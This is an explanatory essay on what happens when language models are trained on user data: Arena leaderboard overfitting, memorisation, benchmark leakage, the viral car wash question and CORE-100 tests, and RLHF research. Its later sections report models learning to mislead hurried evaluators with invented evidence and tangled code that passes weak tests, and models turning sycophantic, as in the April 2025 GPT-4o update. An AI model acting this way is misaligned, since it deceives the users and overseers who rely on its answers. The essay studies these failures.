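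The 26-point gain on ArenaHard is unlikely to be due to chance, because with 500 prompts the margin of error on each win rate is only about four points. A determined developer could probably achieve a larger gain, since Singh and colleagues did not try to find the best mixture or training settings and had less Arena data than the largest companies receive.

The cause of the gain is less certain. The paper doesn't identify the models that wrote the answers in the Arena examples. Many models in the Arena are much stronger than the one trained here, and copying a stronger model can help a lot by itself, as it did for Mistral in Liu and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4o may also have preferred the style of the Arena answers. A cleaner experiment would use one model to write all the training answers, for both Arena and other prompts, so that only the requests differed.

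The evidence that nothing else improved is even weaker. During pre-training, a model learns most of the knowledge that MMLU tests, and a short round of fine-tuning often changes the score very little, whatever the data. Flat scores would be expected if the Arena data taught the model nothing general, but also if it taught the model to reason more carefully through open-ended problems and a multiple-choice test did not measure the improvement.

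The small decline also doesn't show that Arena data harms general ability. The model trained on 30% Arena data did worse than the one trained on 70%, which would be odd if the Arena data caused the decline. Singh and colleagues trained only one model on each mixture, so ordinary variation between training runs could explain the differences. The scores could even count in the Arena data's favour, since the MMLU score fell by only 0.6 points when it replaced 70% of Cohere's curated examples.

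A better test of transfer would use open-ended questions on subjects that Arena's users rarely raise. Singh and colleagues identify some. One released sample of 33,000 Arena conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek but none that mentioned Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out long documents. If the model with 70% Arena data had also beaten the one with none by 26 points on medieval poetry and long contracts, the training would have made it better at answering questions in general. If the lead had vanished on those subjects, the case for a narrow gain would be strong. We can't tell from the experiment which of these would have happened.

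### What Arena's organisers say

Arena disputed much of the paper in a public reply. It objected to the training experiment's claimed gain of 112%, which is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gain was on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts judged by a model rather than by human votes, so Arena argued that it is not evidence about Chatbot Arena itself.

That is a fair correction to any claim about rankings. Singh and colleagues relied on a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the Arena's human preference rankings, but a correlation across conventionally trained models may not hold for a model trained towards one of the two measures. Nobody tested these three models with human voters. The objection doesn't affect the narrower finding that Arena data made a model much better at answering Arena users' prompts, as judged by GPT-4o. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 conference version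 describes the gain as one on ArenaHard and keeps the broader claim of overfitting (learning the peculiarities of one source of data at the expense of everything else).

The organisers also defended the practice itself, writing in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if testing and data help developers serve the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". Judged by U, they are right. A model that answers more of people's actual requests well is a better product, and a leaderboard based on people's requests should rank it higher. But the ranking can mislead readers who take it as a measure of ability on tasks in general, and Singh and colleagues describe the Arena as the go-to leaderboard for ranking the most capable AI systems.

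Another part of the dispute concerns a way to raise a score without any training. Companies could test several unreleased versions of a model on the Arena in private and publish a score only for the best. Singh and colleagues identified 27 such versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 models. Some of the advantage is luck, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. They estimated the expected advantage from choosing the best of N versions as

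√(σ²_true + σ²_noise) × √(2 ln N)

where σ_true is the spread in the versions' real strength on the Arena and σ_noise is the error from having a limited number of votes. For 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, σ_true is zero, σ_noise is 6.34 points and the formula gives about 18 points. Arena put the effect at about 11 points and replied that it disappears as new votes arrive.

Arena's reply accounts for luck but not for real differences between the versions. If the versions' true scores have a spread of 20 points, the same formula puts the winner about 56 points above the average version, however many people vote. The winner is the version that is best at answering Arena's visitors' requests in ways they like, and it need not be the best at anything else. Arena would say that helping a developer find its best model is what the benchmark is for, but selecting a version this way has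 much the same effect as training on the visitors' requests.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. In its reply, it promised to mark scores as provisional if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Its policy dated April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, goes further by treating the score of any model that a company tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. It also calls for a public list of retired models, another of Singh and colleagues' requests. The policy doesn't adopt their most urgent request, a ban on withholding scores, and developers may still test several versions and withdraw them.

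The new rules do little to stop developers from learning from users' requests. Under LMArena's earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a developer testing an unreleased model received samples of up to 20% of the votes. The 2026 policy mentions no such limit, and says that Arena shares conversation data with these developers "to help them improve their models", after removing personal and sensitive information. Developers can benefit from these conversations without training on them. Singh and colleagues point out that a company could use them to decide how much maths or Russian to include in its training data, or to generate similar artificial prompts.

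Since July 2026, Arena has also offered rankings from reward models trained on millions of its users' preferences, according to its *Product Changelog*. The reward models can score a model without new votes, but their standard for a good answer comes from the same population of visitors.

Both sides have a commercial interest in the argument. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges. Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026), *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*.

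### When memorising is the right thing to do

A model that fits its users' past requests very closely has not necessarily learned them in the wrong way. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that memorising rare examples can be necessary for close to the best possible accuracy. Its theory concerns classification, in which a model assigns a label to each input.

Feldman's definition of memorising compares two models. One trains on the full dataset, and the other trains on the same dataset with a single example removed. The learning algorithm has memorised that example's label if the first model gives the label and the second probably would not. Written as a difference of probabilities, this is

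memorisation = P(right on the example, if trained with it) − P(right on the example, if trained without it)

If the probabilities are 95% and 15%, the score is 0.8. The score is near zero for a typical example, because the model would have learned the same thing from many similar examples.

The argument starts from the observation that real data often has a long tail of many kinds of case, each very rare, and some will appear in the training data only once. A learning algorithm can't tell whether such an example is a one-off or the first of a kind that will come back. If it ignores the example and the kind comes back, the model will probably get it wrong. Memorising a one-off does almost no harm, since nobody is likely to ask about it again, so it is better to memorise every such example.

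Suppose a developer's log holds a million requests, and 200,000 of them resemble nothing else in the log. Half of these are typing accidents and oddities that won't recur. The other half are each a different kind of request that turns up about once in every million. The next million requests will then include about 100,000 of those kinds, a tenth of the traffic. A training method that treated every unique request as noise would not help the model with any of them.

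The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that Feldman and Zhang confirmed the theory in practice for image classification. Zheng and Jiang's *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was, by its own account, the first to test the theory on language tasks, and the survey counts its results as further confirmation. The survey also warns that it is unclear how well such theoretical settings represent more typical datasets, and that memorising can make a model worse when many of the labels are wrong.

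Wrong labels are a serious problem for user data. Another survey, *SoK* (2023), explains that during training a mislabelled example looks statistically the same as a useful example of a rare kind. It adds that models are likely to memorise everything in the tail of the data, although only some of it helps with any test case. A user who asks about a rare illness and gives a thumbs-up to a confident wrong answer creates such a mislabelled example. Thousands of other conversations would outweigh the mistake if the question were common, but when the question is rare, the model may have nothing else to learn from.

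Feldman's argument also changes how one should read the invented hundred-type example. The rare types failed to improve because the developer trained only on the common ones. But user data contains rare requests too, and a large company has many of them. A type that makes up 0.25% of traffic appears 2,500 times in a million requests. A developer who sampled and checked those conversations could improve the rare types as well, though U would rise less than it would from improving the common ones.

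All of this concerns accuracy on new cases from the same source as the training data. Memorising the tail can raise both U and the plain average over types, but the theory guarantees no improvement on tasks that users never bring. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) tries to extend the theory. It suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model combine known parts in new ways. To take an invented case, a model would show a modest form of transfer if it memorised one user's explanation of an obscure date format and another's of a regional calendar, then correctly handled a file that uses both.

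### Test questions that users paste into chatbots

Some requests in a company's logs are questions from the tests people use to judge its models. A researcher pastes in a benchmark, a student types out an exam paper, or someone who has read about a puzzle wants to see whether the chatbot can solve it. If the company trains its next model on those conversations, it trains the model on part of the test, even if it kept published copies of the test out of the training data.

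In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), Balloccu and colleagues reviewed 255 research papers that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Taking account of OpenAI's rules on data use, they calculated that researchers had given the company about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks in the first year after the models' release. OpenAI could have trained on these items, but the count does not show that it did, or that any score rose as a result.

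Developers get more use out of a question when they also have its answer, and conversations often supply both. The user may correct a wrong reply, or a human reviewer may write a better one, even if neither knows that the question came from a test.

Default settings now prevent some of these leaks. OpenAI doesn't train on API content by default, so a researcher who runs a benchmark through the API leaks less than one who pastes it into a personal ChatGPT account with training switched on. Arena found that under 1% of its users' prompts resembled items from popular benchmarks, which gives some idea of how much test material turns up in ordinary use. It presented this as good news, because a model that had overfitted to those benchmarks would gain little advantage on the Arena. The figure is less reassuring about leaks, because 1% of 355,575 prompts is about 3,500, and a test such as ArenaHard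 has only 500 items. Many of the matches, though, will have been merely similar questions.

People who build tests now plan for leakage. The ARC Prize Foundation has to send its "semi-private" puzzles to companies' servers to test their models. It requires the companies to agree not to retain the data, but acknowledges that some puzzles may leak over time. As a second defence, it releases a new version of the test roughly once a year. If a model is trained on what people type, a held-out test may enter its training data once people start using the test.

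## Fixing well-known failures one at a time

Many chatbots used to answer "two" when people asked how many r's are in "strawberry". A developer can fix a failure like this with a patch, a change that fixes one known failure and may or may not fix others of the same kind. For instance, training the model on many copies of the right answer might make it reply "three" every time without making it any better at counting letters. Asking about the misspelling "strawbery", which has two r's, would expose this, because the model would probably still reply "three".

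Such blunders hurt a model's reputation, so developers have good reason to fix them. But a model that fails a well-known question usually also fails similar ones that nobody has posted about. A car wash question that spread online in February 2026 is a good case study because researchers have since tested models on many similar questions.

### The car wash question

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user named Kévin described asking four chatbots whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral's chatbot all recommended walking, although he needed the car there to wash it. The post soon reached Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where it drew 943 comments, according to Jo (2026) in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*.

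Within days, Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service, asked 53 of them the question. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reported that 11 chose driving on the first try. When Opper asked each model ten more times, five chose driving every time and 33 never did. Claude Opus 4.6 was right all ten times, and every other Claude model was wrong all ten times. Opper also had the firm Rapidata give 10,000 people the same two options, and 71.5% chose driving. Most of the models did worse, but the figure is low enough to suggest that many people answer such questions without much thought.

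Some models gave the right answer for a bad reason. Perplexity's Sonar first chose driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In ten later runs it made the same argument but concluded every time that the user should walk. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has taken account of where the car is. It is also weak evidence that the failure has been fixed. Kimi K2.5 was right in five runs out of ten, and a model that is right half the time has a one-in-four chance of failing one test and passing the next without having changed.

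### Possible causes of a repair

By early March, Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, was saying that models would no longer get the car wash question wrong if people tried it at home. The example was on Reddit, she explained in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, so "It's been learned." She gave no test results, and her account of how models learn makes such a quick fix seem unlikely. She said that a model doesn't learn from its mistakes until its developer trains it again, and that a single correction then competes with many millions of other pieces of data.

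Later tests contradict her claim, at least as a general one. For *The Carwash Test*, Christopher Horrocks gave nine chatbots a slightly reworded version in March, and roughly half failed. For *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Horrocks ran it 51 more times on 3 May, with more chatbots and settings, and got 21 wrong answers. A later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, used the original wording, and 36 of 49 models recommended walking. But that poll included at least one model, GLM-5, that Opper had already tested in February, and a released model can't learn about a viral post unless its developer retrains it. So Danilevsky could still be right about some newer models.

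When a newer model answers "drive", the simplest explanation is that it is a better model. Claude Opus 4.6 didn't learn the answer from Kévin's post, because Anthropic (2026) was already correcting the model's system card, the report published with it, on 6 February. Newer models aren't always better at the question, though. In Opper's test, GPT-5 got it right seven times out of ten, and the later GPT-5.2 never did. Mistral's chatbot answered correctly in two of its three modes in March but in none in May, after Mistral had replaced the model behind it.

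Longer reasoning can also fix the answer. Horrocks found that with reasoning off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word. With reasoning on, every GPT model except 5.4 was right. *The Car Wash Problem* reports that Qwen3-14B, an older open model from Alibaba, was right 75% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning, even without a special prompt.

A company can therefore change the answer by changing how long a model reasons by default, and user feedback can prompt that change. Anthropic changed the default in its coding tool, Claude Code, after users complained that Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for too long. But more reasoning doesn't always help. In April, DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer partway through its reasoning, then treated the question as a riddle and recommended walking.

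Another possible cause is the system prompt, the instructions a company places before the user's message. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of several system prompts, with the car wash 100 metres away. With no system prompt the model was never right, and telling it to act as an expert adviser made no difference. Adding facts about the user, including that her car was parked in the driveway, raised the success rate to 30%. Replacing those facts with an instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result, in that order, raised the rate to 85%. The model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, and as getting the person there in the three failures.

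That repair mostly failed in longer prompts. In a follow-up study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same template gave 100 correct answers out of 100 on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it was the only instruction. Inside a longer prompt of the kind real products use, the success rate was between 0% and 30%.

A chatbot can also look up the answer. In another poll on Opper's site, Perplexity's Sonar Pro recommended taking the car and cited web pages about the car wash test. Its answer could have changed as soon as those pages appeared, without any new training.

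The evidence is weakest for the two causes that involve training on the question itself, either because public discussion of it ended up in the training data or because a developer added examples on purpose. The best possible example is DeepSeek R1, which failed in April and passed in May. Horrocks reports that DeepSeek updated the model in between but makes no claim about why the answer changed, and with so few runs the change may have been luck. Horrocks also suggests that Anthropic's models may do well because their training included the question, but couldn't check this from outside the company.

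### The gift card test

Even if we knew that training had changed a model's answer from "walk" to "drive", we wouldn't know what it had learned. It might now take account of where the car is, or it might have a habit of answering "drive" whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tell these apart by changing one fact. If the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, the car can stay at home. A model that takes account of the car should answer "walk", but a model with the habit will still answer "drive".

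Two questions like these form a minimal pair, which means that they differ in one fact and that this fact reverses the right answer. Let pA be how often a model picks the constraint-respecting action (here, driving) when the constraint applies, and pR how often it picks that action when the constraint is gone. Selectivity is the difference between them:

S = pA − pR

A model that always answers "drive" has pA = 1 and pR = 1, so its selectivity is 0, the same as a model that tosses a coin. To score 1, a model must always recommend driving to wash the car and walking to buy the gift card.

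Li and colleagues built a set of 100 such pairs, called CORE-100, covering many everyday decisions. The edits are tiny. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the best choice. Five people rated each version, and a pair qualified only if at least four agreed on the answer for both versions. In July 2026, the researchers had ten models answer every version seven times, choosing between two labelled options. These are the results for five of the models and the human raters.

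| | Constraint applies (pA) | Constraint removed (pR) | Selectivity (S) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

All ten models applied constraints that weren't there more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed one, so it would have come first on an ordinary test containing only questions where the constraint applies, but it came fourth on selectivity. GPT-5.4 scored 0.92 and the human raters 0.96, but once the reason for an action was gone, GPT-5.4 still chose that action three times as often as they did. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to decide which pairs to keep.

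An ordinary test overstates a model's accuracy on the pairs by half the difference between the two error rates:

overstatement = ½ × (pR − (1 − pA))

GPT-5.4 got 92% of the questions right when the constraint applied, but it also applied absent constraints 31% of the time. Its accuracy over both halves of the pairs was only about 80%, so testing only the questions where the constraint applied would overstate it by about 11 points.

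Selectivity weights the two mistakes equally, which makes sense for testing whether a model's answer depends on the facts. A model that gives the same answer regardless will score zero, whichever answer it favours. In daily life, though, the mistakes usually aren't equally bad. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, while walking to the car wash leaves the car dirty, so many users would reasonably prefer a model that errs towards driving.

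The results also give some indication that developers haven't crudely patched the car wash question. In 16 of the pairs, as with the car wash, the right choice depends on whether some object has to be at the destination. The pR on these pairs was 0.19, slightly lower than for any other kind of constraint. We'd expect it to be unusually high if training had given models a habit of answering "drive".

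Most models still had the original problem. Averaged over all ten, pA was 0.73 on these pairs and at least 0.92 on every other kind. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.47. When a user wanted new tyres put on a car at a shop across the street, the average model recommended driving just 46% of the time. These averages could hide a crude patch to one model, but most of the models clearly hadn't acquired even the habit.

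### How much the car counts

Li and colleagues also measured how strongly seven open models favoured walking. Instead of letting a model write a reply, they calculated the probability that its next word would be "walk" or "drive" and combined the two into a score:

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score favours walking and a negative one favours driving. The researchers repeated this at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for a trip to the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where the user doesn't need the car.

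If a model treated the car as essential, they reasoned, its score for the car wash would stay below zero and hardly change with distance. But in all seven models, the score fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, and was lower for the car wash by a roughly constant amount. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash at 10 metres. That difference was too small for the model to favour driving until the car wash was two kilometres away.

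Only GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. It had little preference for walking even to get coffee 10 metres away, where it scored 0.9, so a small shift was enough to lower the score to −2.1 for the car wash. Li and colleagues conclude that this weak preference explains its success, and that the model doesn't treat the car as essential any more than the other models do.

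The shape of the curves doesn't quite prove that, because someone who knows the car has to be at the car wash may still feel surer about driving five kilometres than 50 metres. The scores also describe a model's answer before any reasoning. Qwen3-14B favoured walking in all six wordings of the car wash question here, but it was right three times out of four when it could reason first. The opposite happened with GPT-OSS-120B, which chose driving in only one of ten runs when Opper asked it for a choice and an explanation.

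The scores also show that a single pair of questions can mislead. At 10 metres, GPT-OSS-120B favoured walking for coffee and driving for the car wash, so it would pass a paired test made of those two questions, but its selectivity on CORE-100 was only 0.64. Suppose further training lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 6 on every walk-or-drive question, whatever the purpose of the trip. It would then score 2.4 for coffee and −1.1 for the car wash and would also pass, even though needing the car would make no more difference to its scores than before. A large and varied set of pairs makes passing by luck much less likely.

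### A prompt that looked like a fix

Before building CORE-100, Li and colleagues made a broader test called HOB, with 500 prompts about everyday decisions. GPT-5.4 seemed to do better on it when told to list the conditions that must be true for the user to reach the goal, and only then answer. The share of prompts it got right in all ten attempts rose from 65.8% to 74.8%.

The same instruction did not improve its selectivity on CORE-100, where pA rose by only 0.004 and pR by 0.049. S therefore fell by about 0.04. The researchers compared many combinations of prompts and models, so the fall could be chance. On a test made up only of questions where the constraint applies, the instruction would have looked harmless.

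The contrast between the two tests isn't quite as clear as it sounds, because the researchers had removed the constraint from 141 of HOB's 500 prompts. GPT-5.4 improved by 12.1 points on those prompts and by 10.6 points on the main prompts, where the constraint applied. Unlike CORE-100, HOB also has pairs that differ by about ten words on average and written answers graded by another model. Li and colleagues can't say which of these differences explains the disagreement. But CORE-100 is the better controlled test, and only one of its 12 main combinations of instruction and model produced a statistically reliable gain, again of about 0.04.

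A different instruction made DeepSeek R1 much less selective. The researchers told it to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, and to check whether its answer would still work. The model then answered as if the constraint always applied. Its pA barely changed, but its pR rose by 0.31, which cut its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53.

Automatic grading could have a similar effect during training. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade a sample of the answers and gave it each scenario's original constraint as background, for example that a drive-through requires a vehicle. On questions where that constraint no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When it was given only the question, the correct answer and the response, all its grades were right. Training a model on rewards from the grader with the extra background would penalise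 the model for advising people to walk when they only wanted a gift card.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

The car wash question has a sensible answer, but *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) also studies a related failure with requests that can't work at all. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 such requests, padded with numbers that a model could use in a calculation. For example, a user might plan to carry water in a slotted spoon or pay with a photograph of banknotes. To succeed, a model has to point out the problem without going on to produce a plan.

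The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 54.8% of the items. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 45.5%, and eight models were below 30%. These figures don't measure how often the models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues chose difficult items. They had a strong model attempt each candidate question. If it avoided the trap, another model rewrote the question to hide the trap better, and only questions that produced a failure could enter the benchmark. This selection partly explains the low scores. Some of the differences between models could also reflect how closely each one's weaknesses match those of the model used for selection.

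Wu and colleagues then tested whether the models lacked the knowledge to see the problem. They took the cases in which a model had recognised the trap but complied anyway, and asked four models about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. Each model answered correctly in more than 90% of these cases. They concluded that the models have the relevant common sense, but that the way a request is framed keeps them from using it.

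This is convincing for the re-examined cases, though not very surprising, since the model had already shown some awareness of the problem in each of them. For Claude Opus 4.6, these cases made up 13.2% of all items, or about a quarter of its failures. The experiment doesn't cover the other failures, including those in which the model never mentioned anything wrong, so it can't establish that all the missing answers could have been elicited.

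Telling a model to check first whether the task was feasible also substantially raised the scores of the two models Wu and colleagues tried. But every item in SaliTrap contains a trap, so the benchmark can't show whether the instruction makes a model object to workable requests. Li and colleagues found that kind of side effect when they removed the constraint.

### How far one correction spreads

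Neither Li and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues had access to the companies' training data, so their results don't show that a developer trained on user logs to fix the car wash question. Both groups tested finished models and didn't train a model on a single correction to see what else would change, so their results are only indirect evidence of how far such a correction spreads.

If a developer corrects a model that used to answer "walk" to the car wash question, they could get a good idea of what it learned by also asking it about the tyre shop and the gift card.

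| What the model learned | Washing the car | Having tyres fitted | Buying a gift card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answer to one question | Drive | Walk | Walk |
| A habit of recommending driving | Drive | Drive | Drive |
| To take account of the car | Drive | Drive | Walk |

Only a model that had learned to take account of the car would get all three right. Even that would be modest transfer, because the questions are so alike. Correct answers to questions with constraints unrelated to cars, such as a closed shop or an expired document, would be stronger evidence of general capability.

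Claude Opus 4.6 is an example of a model with a broad ability of this kind. It answered the car wash question correctly in all ten of Opper's runs, and it was right on all 16 CORE-100 scenarios in which an object had to be at the destination. A patch for the viral post can't be the reason, because the model was finished before the question went viral. But on HOB, where it had to write its own answers to such questions, it got only 80.6% right. We can learn much less about how corrections spread from GPT-5.4's poor results on the related questions, because it was still failing the original question in Horrocks's test in May.

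The result for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, is harder to interpret. In a single run on Opper's site, it answered "drive" and explained that the car has to be at the washing location. It may have worked this out, or it may have learned the explanation from its training data, since many web pages contained it by then. Asking about the tyre shop and the gift card, instead of repeating the car wash question, would help to show which.

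Training on many different corrections at once differs from fixing failures one at a time, but its benefit may also fail to carry over to harder questions. In Liu, Zhang and Choi's experiment, training on users' complaints helped small models only with short questions.

User logs also provide one-sided examples of the car wash question. People complain when a chatbot tells them to walk there with a dirty car at home, but hardly anyone would report that it had correctly told them to walk there to buy a gift card. A developer who trained only on the complaints would have many examples in which "drive" was the right answer and very few in which it was wrong. A model that habitually recommended driving would fit those examples just as well as one that considered whether the car needed to be there. To rule out that habit, the developer would have to find or write questions like the gift card one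 separately.

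## Winning users' approval without giving more correct answers

People who complain that a chatbot told them to walk to the car wash know the answer was wrong. But someone who asks for a summary of a forty-page lease usually can't tell whether it is accurate, because they asked for it to avoid reading the lease. They judge the summary by how it reads, and training on such judgements can teach a model to write summaries that read better but are no more accurate.

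### Correctness, approval and the reward signal

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three rewards that are easy to confuse. (RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a model against a reward model built from people's judgements.)

- Correctness is what the developer really wants. Establishing it may take several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive to do for every response.
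- Approval is the verdict of one person with a few minutes to spare.
- The reward signal is a cheap automatic imitation of that verdict, and it is the only one of the three that training raises directly.

A reward model trained on the judgments of hurried people learns the shortcuts they use to judge answers. If they trust answers that contain statistics, the reward model will give such answers high scores, even when the statistics are invented. Training then makes invented statistics more frequent, and people approve of them too. Reward scores and approval both rise, but the answers are correct no more often than before.

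Even a mild bias can have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, treat training as a reweighting of the responses a model already gives. It multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here r is the response's reward, and β is how hard the training pushes. Take a question in which the user states a mistaken belief, and assume for simplicity that every answer agreeing with the user scores d higher than every answer correcting them. Then

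new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(βd)

In an invented example, a model agrees with users 40% of the time, and people prefer the agreeing answer in 62% of comparisons (d = 0.5). Gentle training (β = 0.2) raises agreement to 42%. Stronger training (β = 4) raises it to 83%, although people's preference for agreement is no stronger. If people preferred the correcting answer instead (negative d), the same training would make the model correct users more often.

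### Persuading evaluators in three minutes

Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a model received a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, chose between two possible answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every official test, with an average of 34 tests per problem.

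The researchers used small models from 2023, with seven billion parameters. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on about 39,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they first watched how people checked code. Evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest official tests. The correlation between this reward and evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation among the evaluators themselves.

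Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the answers to the reading task. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students experienced in Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators in both groups earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after the training.

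| | Reading, reward from similar verdicts | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three cases. The false positive rate, shown in the last row, rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 points. With the first reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

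Evaluators were no less careful after the training. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after, and programmers spent slightly longer on the new programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the outputs had become harder to fault. Before training, the reading model sometimes defended one answer and then drifted into defending the other. Afterwards, it argued consistently for the wrong answer and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators had to rely on their own simple tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. In one example, evaluators caught the error in a program written before training that passed 58.3% of the official tests, but were fooled by one written after training that passed only 26.8%.

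As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the false positive rate increased much less. The main problem was therefore the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself. On the reading task, the control model became more capable without appearing so, the reverse of the main result. It chose the right answer more often, but its explanations were unconvincing and left many evaluators unsure.

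### What the reward models couldn't see

The reading result is weaker evidence than it appears. For their paper *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that neither reward model for the reading task was given the passage. Each received only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

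The model also had limited information during training, because the code cut each passage down to its opening. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these extracts contained too little information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model ended up giving the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then ran a corrected version with the reward model based on general human preferences. Both models saw the full passage, and a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering replaced the old one. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but hid the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the passage. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other reading experiment. In the programming task, the code had truncated about a third of the problem descriptions,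 a less serious flaw. But a tight limit on program length may also have encouraged the dense code that confused evaluators.

Wen and colleagues told their critics that the missing information was part of the design, since a real evaluator with little time can't check a long document either. That fairly describes the person with the forty-page lease. But the paper presented its training as a standard, innocuous setup and did not mention the missing information. The reading result is best taken as showing what can happen when whoever scores an answer can't check it, and it is a poor guide to how often normal post-training misleads people.

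### Length, layout and confidence

People can also prefer an answer for its form. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that evaluators approve flawed answers that are assertive, sycophantic or long. They also cite an experiment by Singhal and colleagues (2023), in which a model's answers got longer and worse after it was trained to score well on a reward model built from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

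The formula for pairwise votes shows how this happens. Split each answer's score into its quality, q, and a bonus for its length, L, in hundreds of words. The chance that a person prefers A to B is then

1 / (1 + e^−(q_A − q_B + w(L_A − L_B)))

where w is the pull of length. If w is 0.4, an answer that is 200 words longer than an equally good rival wins 69% of the time. Training can raise an answer's score just as well with extra words as with better content, and extra words are usually easier to produce.

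With enough votes, an analyst can estimate how much length affects users' choices and compare models as if their answers were equally long. The same method works for headings, lists and bold type. It can overcorrect, because a longer answer may win by including a worked example, and subtracting the effect of length then removes some real quality. The correction also can't detect false claims, such as invented statistics, because they don't make an answer longer than true ones would.

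### When the person asking also does the rating

Training on user data gives a model a particularly strong incentive to agree with users, because the person who holds a mistaken belief also rates the answer. A paid reviewer who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia will mark down an answer that says Sydney, but a user who believes the capital is Sydney may reward that answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings from the person who wrote the prompt produce more sycophantic models than ratings from someone else. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, has suggested the same thing in a comment quoted in Lambert's *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025).

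Shapira and colleagues did not test that conjecture, but they measured how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess or an objection to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The responses endorsing the mistake scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers led to more agreement on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and to more correction on the others.

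### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o, a model that millions of people used in ChatGPT. It released an update to the model on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

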